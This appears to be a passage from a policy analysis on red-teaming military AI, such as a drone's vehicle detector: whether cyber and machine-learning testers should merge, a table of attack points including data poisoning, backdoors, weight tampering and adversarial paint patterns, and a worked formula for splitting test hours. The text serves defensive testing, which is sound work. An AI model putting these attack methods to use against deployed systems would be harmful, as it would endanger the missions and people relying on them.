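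Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber teams already deal with a few flaws that have no fix, including Spectre, a weakness built into modern processors. This is their answer to the common objection that many flaws in models can't be fixed. Engineers block the known attacks and add other defenses against the rest. For AI, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general weakness and each particular attack as separate findings. A finding that painted patterns can fool a detector might stay open for years, while a finding that white stripes fool version 12 can close when version 13 recognizes striped trucks. This would also solve much of the bookkeeping problem with findings that retraining only partly fixes.

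### The case for keeping them apart

People who prefer separate teams argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that applying cybersecurity's procedures to it would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Some want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and rewards for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care about the distinction. That is a good argument for testing the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that all the testers have to report to the same manager.

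In 2021, Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, made a more practical case for a dedicated DoD AI red team. She argued that the DoD lacked technical talent and that decision-makers were giving adversarial machine learning too little priority. A central team would give universities, laboratories and allies one place to bring their research. It might have to hire contractors at first, but DeHenre wanted the DoD to lead and staff it eventually because she thought some parts of warfare should not be outsourced. She imagined that joining the team would become as competitive as entering the Air Force Weapons School.

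Her point about talent still holds. Suppose the DoD had 20 cyber red teams but only eight people who could design an attack on a model and make it work outdoors. If each specialist joined a different team, 12 teams would have none, and each specialist would work alone. A central group could instead send them out in four pairs for four weeks at a time, making about 50 visits a year. The numbers are invented, but pooling has an advantage as long as specialists are much scarcer than teams.

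Merging the teams also carries a risk that Sinha and colleagues don't weigh. They praise cyber teams for clearing the easy flaws first, since real attackers start there. A merged team of nine hackers and one machine-learning specialist could follow that rule for years and keep putting off tests of the model. A separate machine-learning group with its own budget couldn't put off that work.

The two sides disagree more about organization than about tests. For the next few years, the best arrangement is probably joint testing, in which a certified cyber team leads the engagement on any network in use and a central group lends it specialists in attacking models. As these specialists become more common, cyber teams can hire their own. DeHenre's focal point would still be useful for research and training.

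The National Academies add a division of labor that works under either arrangement. They want cyber testing to include attacks on the AI component, and they want red teams to work very closely with ordinary testers. A red team is good at finding new attacks, so having it repeat each one on every new version of the model wastes its time. Once a red team discovers that stripes hide trucks from the model, for example, ordinary testers can add pictures of striped trucks to the test data and test the model on them after each retraining.

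### How a bad division shows

Suppose a cyber team gets into the drone program's data store and can read the footage but not change it. An AI team, working on its own copy, plants a backdoor that hides marked tanks 80% of the time. The commander then reads in the summary that an intruder could poison the detector with 80% success. Each team did its job properly, but neither obtained the write access the attack requires.

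To save time, red teams often assume a step of an attack instead of performing it, which they call using a white card. This is reasonable if the report mentions it. The 2026 manual requires cyber test reports to describe the use of white cards and the evidence that each attack succeeded. It also lets programs test the steps of an attack at separate events if the combined data supports a judgment about the whole attack. The steps have to match, so the AI team should use only the permissions that the cyber team obtained, on the same version of the model, or state any exceptions clearly.

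The opposite failure is a clean report that covers only part of the system. Suppose a cyber team spends six weeks on the network, the owners repair everything it finds, and the report lists no serious flaws. Under the manual, such results go to the official who decides whether the system may operate. The official sees a clean report on "the system", although nobody tested whether a painted truck would fool the detector or tried to alter its weights.

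Listing who tested each point of attack would reveal both problems. Bastian's example pipeline has eight such points, and a program with a tank-spotting drone could divide them as follows.

| Point of attack | Who could lead | What they would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Staging scenes so that misleading footage enters training | Machine-learning specialists | Vehicles and a range |
| Tampering with the sensors | Electronic warfare testers | The model's output, to measure the effect |
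| Corrupting the feed from sensors to storage | Cyber red team | Altered frames that pass the developers' checks |
| Entering the data store to poison it | Cyber red team | False labels or a backdoor to plant |
| Altering the model directly | Cyber red team | Edited weights that still pass the accuracy test |
| Degrading the feed to the deployed model | Cyber red team | Operators, to see whether they notice |
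| Querying the model to copy it or recover its training data | Machine-learning specialists | An account like one an intruder could get |
| Showing the camera a patch or a backdoor trigger | Machine-learning specialists | A vehicle, an aircraft and the cyber team's evidence on whether the weights can be stolen |

The cyber team leads on four of these eight, but needs a machine-learning specialist to prepare the material for three of them. The program should add a column for what the testers did, marking each step as achieved, granted or not attempted. An official reading the clean network report would then see that the last row is marked "not attempted" and could ask why before approving the drone.

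## Dividing a red team's hours, with a worked example

Most red teams will not have enough hours to test everything, so they may have to skip a test such as trying to fool the AI with a painted truck. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained red teams to meet growing demand for cyber tests. The planner therefore needs a method that others can check for choosing what to leave out.

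### What red teams have published

No red team appears to have published how it divides its hours between intrusion and attacking models. Microsoft comes closest. Its testers, Bullwinkel and colleagues, count more than 80 operations since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots. About three-quarters of the products therefore had other software around the model, but these figures don't show how much time the testers spent on that software.

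Microsoft also reports the shares of each year's operations devoted to finding security flaws and harmful content. Its "security" category includes both stolen credentials and prompt injection, so these figures don't separate the two kinds of attack either.

Prices give a rough idea of a red team's budget. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* lists prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. At an assumed $250 an hour, that would buy 100 to 800 person-hours. The three known SABER contracts total about $12.6 million for eight experiments, or nearly $1.6 million per experiment, but much of that presumably pays for developing tools.

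SABER doesn't provide a staffing ratio to copy. DARPA told bidders that a team with only cyber skills would be competitive, and that it might or might not hire several teams with the same skills. According to Bastian's slides, DARPA wants the program to end with a software agent that recommends which attacks to try on a given system. For now, a planner has to choose them by hand.

### Listing the attacks and valuing them

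The procedure has five steps:

1. List what would harm the mission, and work back from each harm to the ways an enemy could cause it.
2. Mark which of these attack paths need a break-in, and drop any that can't work, such as a small printed pattern against a distant camera.
3. For each remaining path, estimate how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the owners could prevent if they knew about it.
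4. Divide the hours.
5. Revise the division after the first findings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also start from the harm, because a team that starts from its favorite attacks is less likely to find anything that matters in practice. They skip attacks that are unlikely to work, such as giving base64-encoded instructions to a small language model that may not understand them. Sinha and colleagues want teams to estimate mission value and likelihood before the engagement starts.

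Suppose analysts at a headquarters use a detector to search drone and satellite pictures for vehicles. The first two steps might produce this list.

| Harm to the mission | How an enemy could cause it | Needs a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts miss an armored column | Paint or cover the vehicles | No |
| Analysts miss an armored column | Change labels in the training data | Yes |
| Analysts waste time on false targets | Put out decoys | No |
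| Pictures arrive too late to use | Wipe or lock the servers | Yes |
| The enemy learns which roads the headquarters is watching | Read the analysts' searches with a stolen login | Yes |

The planner then assigns the first three paths to the machine-learning line of testing and the last two to the intrusion line. Changing labels could go in either, but it stays with machine learning for now because someone has to show that the false labels would fool the detector.

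The second system is a drone that carries its detector on board and spends most of its time offline. The inputs for both systems are invented. A harm score of 100 means losing the system for a week. Each line has one row, which combines the figures for its paths.

| System and line | Chance in a year | Harm | Share the owners could prevent | Value of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, intrusion | 40% | 100 | 75% | 30 |
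| Headquarters, machine learning | 20% | 50 | 50% | 5 |
| Drone, intrusion | 10% | 100 | 80% | 8 |
| Drone, machine learning | 40% | 80 | 50% | 16 |

A line's value is the product of its other three figures. It is the largest amount of expected harm that testing could remove if the team had unlimited time and the owners acted on everything it found. The headquarters has many accounts to steal and analysts who may notice what the detector missed, so intrusion is worth six times as much there. An offline drone has few accounts to steal, but an enemy can put anything in front of its camera.

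### Deriving the split

Testers usually find the easy flaws first, so each hour on a line is worth less than the one before. A simple way to model this is to assume that every hour removes the same small fraction of whatever harm remains. In h hours, testing a line of value V then removes

V(1 − e^(−h/τ))

Here e is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is a number of hours that sets how quickly returns on the line diminish. With τ at 100, the team removes about 1% of what remains each hour. It has removed 63% of the starting total after 100 hours, 86% after 200 and 95% after 300. Both the curve and the value of 100 are assumptions.

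Call the total hours H, the value of the intrusion line Vc and the value of the machine-learning line Vm. If intrusion gets h hours, machine learning gets H − h. One more hour then removes about

(Vc/τ)·e^(−h/τ) on intrusion, and (Vm/τ)·e^(−(H−h)/τ) on machine learning.

If either amount is larger, the planner should move an hour to that line. The best split is where they are equal. Both sides are divided by τ, so it cancels there:

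Vc·e^(−h/τ) = Vm·e^(−(H−h)/τ)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln Vc − h/τ = ln Vm − (H − h)/τ

and collecting the terms in h gives

h = (H + τ·ln(Vc/Vm)) / 2

If h comes out above H, intrusion gets all the hours, and if it comes out below zero, intrusion gets none.

An easier way to apply this is to give the more valuable line a head start of τ times the natural logarithm of the ratio, then divide the remaining hours equally. For a ratio of six and a τ of 100 hours, the head start is 179 hours.

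### The headquarters and the drone

With 400 hours, the headquarters team spends the first 179 on intrusion and splits the other 221 evenly, for a total of about 290 hours on intrusion and 110 on machine learning. With only 100 hours, the team spends all of them on intrusion, because they don't cover the 179-hour head start.

| How the headquarters team spends its hours | Harm removed with 100 hours | Harm removed with 400 hours |
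|---|---|---|
| Everything on intrusion | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| Half on each line | 13.8 | 30.3 |
| The best split | 19.0 | 31.7 |

With 400 hours, even an equal split between intrusion testing and adversarial machine learning does better than giving all the time to intrusion testing, which is worth six times as much. By hour 300, the intrusion testers have removed 95% of what they could, so the last 100 hours add very little.

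Even if a practitioner is right that intrusion is the greater threat, a red team should spend all its time on intrusion only if it has no more hours than the head start. If intrusion were worth 100 times as much, the head start would be 461 hours, and a team with more time than that should still test the model.

For the drone, machine learning gets the 69-hour head start. A 400-hour budget splits into about 165 hours for intrusion and 235 for machine learning. A 100-hour budget splits into about 15 for intrusion and 85 for machine learning, though 15 hours may not be enough to break into any system. Giving machine learning all 100 hours would lose less than 2% of the benefit, so a sensible planner would probably do that.

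The best split leaves the same expected harm on both lines, about 1.7 points each for the headquarters with 400 hours. This is reassuring if the enemy can switch methods, because neither line is an obviously better target. The model doesn't allow for switching, however, so if repairs to the network lead the enemy to paint more trucks, the planner should raise the estimate for paint.

### If the ratio is wrong by a factor of three

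An error of this size is quite likely. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with full knowledge of a model succeeded 100% of the time, while those with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic settings. A planner could therefore be wrong by a factor of three just from not knowing whether the enemy has a copy of the detector.

The logarithm in the formula limits how much an error in the ratio changes the split. With τ at 100, tripling the ratio shifts 55 hours from one line to the other, whatever the budget, unless one line is already at zero. The table rounds to the nearest five hours and lists intrusion first.

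| System | Ratio of intrusion to machine learning | Split of 100 hours | Split of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, as estimated | 6 | 100 / 0 | 290 / 110 |
| Headquarters, three times higher | 18 | 100 / 0 | 345 / 55 |
| Headquarters, three times lower | 2 | 85 / 15 | 235 / 165 |
| Drone, as estimated | 1/2 | 15 / 85 | 165 / 235 |
| Drone, three times higher | 3/2 | 70 / 30 | 220 / 180 |
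| Drone, three times lower | 1/6 | 0 / 100 | 110 / 290 |

If a team with 400 hours plans on an estimate of the ratio that is off by a factor of three in either direction, it removes only 1 to 2.4% less harm than it could have, so it isn't worth arguing for weeks about whether the ratio is four or eight.

With a small budget, a wrong estimate does more harm when the two lines are close in value. If the drone's true ratio is 3/2 and the team splits 100 hours 15 to 85, it loses about 23% of the possible benefit. The headquarters team risks less with its 100 hours, because intrusion gets most of them even if the ratio is only 2. A planner with few hours should therefore work hardest on the estimates when it isn't clear which line is worth more.

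Returns may also diminish faster on one line than on the other. Suppose AI tools let the headquarters team search the network twice as fast, so that τ falls to 50 for intrusion and stays at 100 for machine learning. The next hour is then equally valuable on both lines at about 215 hours for intrusion and 185 for machine learning. Better intrusion tools therefore give a team with 400 hours a reason to spend more time on the model, but a team with 100 hours would still spend all of them on intrusion.

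Slow field trials can raise a line's share of a large budget of hours and lower its share of a small one. If τ for the drone's machine-learning line is 200, because each pattern needs a vehicle and a flight, that line gets about 265 of 400 hours instead of 235, but about 65 of 100 hours instead of 85. A team should take the quick findings first when time is short, and keep going on the slow line when it has plenty.

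### When one break-in serves both lines

SABER's red team has to gain access as part of its attack on the model, so some of its hours count toward both intrusion and machine learning. Suppose the headquarters team needs 40 hours to reach the training data, and the machine-learning testers can use the same access. The 400 hours then count as 440, which the formula divides into 310 for intrusion and 130 for machine learning, with the 40 shared hours included in both. The team therefore spends 40 hours on the shared break-in, 270 on other intrusion tests and 90 on the model alone.

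The difference between the lines is still 179 hours, since the saving is shared equally. But the break-in now has to come early, or the machine-learning testers will spend their first week waiting for the access it provides. If the break-in fails, the owners can grant that access.

Repairs can overlap as well. Suppose 3 of the 5 points on the headquarters' machine-learning line come from changed labels. If the owners secure the stolen accounts that let an intruder into the data store, they also prevent the label changes, without changing the detector. Moving those 3 points to intrusion makes the values 33 for intrusion and 2 for machine learning, and the split becomes about 340 hours to 60.

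This is the best argument for putting intrusion first, but it applies only to attacks that need a break-in. Repairing the network doesn't affect the 2 remaining points, which are for paint and decoys. The drone's machine-learning line is mostly for paint and decoys, so the drone's split would hardly change.

### Revising after the first findings

If the team followed the head start literally, no headquarters tester would look at the model until hour 180, which is a bad idea when the ratio is a guess. The team will spend 110 hours on the model anyway, so it can use 20 of them in the first week without adding to the total.

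If the machine-learning line is worth 5 points, those 20 hours should lead to fixes worth about 0.9 points. If they lead to fixes worth 2.7 points instead, the line looks three times as valuable as the planner thought, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2 and the split moves from 290–110 to 235–165.

The team can also estimate τ from its own records instead of assuming a value. If the first 50 hours on a line produce eight findings and the next 50 produce five of similar severity, then 5/8 = e^(−50/τ), which gives a τ of about 106 hours. This estimate is very noisy. Even if both periods were equally productive, chance would produce a gap of three or more findings about half the time. A planner should pool several engagements before trusting the result, and move only some of the hours after a surprising first week.

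A red team should spend some of its hours retesting repaired systems. Microsoft made its Phi-3 language models safer through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They warn that a repair can introduce new risks. The formula counts harm as removed once someone has found the flaw, so a team that never checks the repairs will overestimate how much harm it removed.

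### Guessed likelihoods

The chances of attack are the weakest inputs. Raff and colleagues rate the likelihood of evasion as low when the attacker has minimal access to the model and medium when the attacker has partial knowledge. They rate the likelihood of every white-box attack as near zero. They say they based these ratings on the scenarios and their own judgment, and they had the average company in mind. The near-zero rating would be badly wrong for a drone that regularly crashes behind enemy lines, because the enemy could take the model out of the wreck.

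People can also agree on a word such as "low" when one might mean 1% and another 10%, a difference that changes the ratio by a factor of ten and moves 115 hours. Planners should write down a number and a range, then run the formula at both ends of the range. If both results give the machine-learning line at least 55 hours, the team can start on those hours while people argue about the rest.

Apruzzese and colleagues advise defenders to put the most likely threats first, but the likeliest one may already have had 300 hours of testing.

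Testers can sometimes measure instead of guessing. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully rechecking a random sample of a model's answers, which puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. If testers recheck 300 answers and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, and successful attacks can't be more common than errors. This works well for an accurate model, but for a detector that misses three targets in ten on an ordinary day, the limit is about 30%, which is too high to be useful.

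### Testing what the team already knows

A team finds more of the problems it is skilled at finding. Suppose both lines are worth 10 points, but the team consists of network testers who learn about models four times as slowly, with a τ of 400 instead of 100. Fifty hours on each line would remove 3.9 points on intrusion and 1.2 on machine learning. A planner relying on these results would conclude that intrusion work is more than three times as valuable and give it more hours, even though the two threats are equal.

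DoD teams may be prone to this, because the AI expertise DOT&E wants its cyber testers to have is in using AI to attack and defend networks.

AI specialists have the opposite habit. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI teams have narrowed red teaming, which began as an exercise in critical thinking, to a search for flaws in individual models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests that planners ask before the work starts what biases or blind spots the team's membership may create and how many members come from outside the organization.

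The planner should divide the hours first and then find people to fill them, borrowing specialists if necessary. If nobody suitable is available for the 110 hours on the headquarters' model, the plan should show them as unfilled, because giving them to the network testers would hide the shortage from the people who could fix it.

### Counting unfixable findings as worthless

The drone example used 50% as the share of harm from attacks on the model that the drone's owners could prevent. A planner who believes that nobody can patch a neural network might enter 5% instead. The machine-learning line would then be worth 1.6 points instead of 16, and intrusion's share of 400 hours would rise from 165 to 280, a larger change than a threefold error in the likelihood would cause.

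An entry of 5% is too low if the owners can do anything besides patch the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that no system is completely secure, so practical security aims to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. Suppose the red team finds a paint pattern that hides trucks from the drone, and retraining doesn't help. If the unit sends a second drone with a thermal camera over important roads, and it finds half of the trucks the first one missed, the finding has prevented half of the harm.

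The planner should ask the unit about such workarounds before filling in the table. Engineers know whether they can repair the detector, but they may not know whether the unit has a second drone to send.
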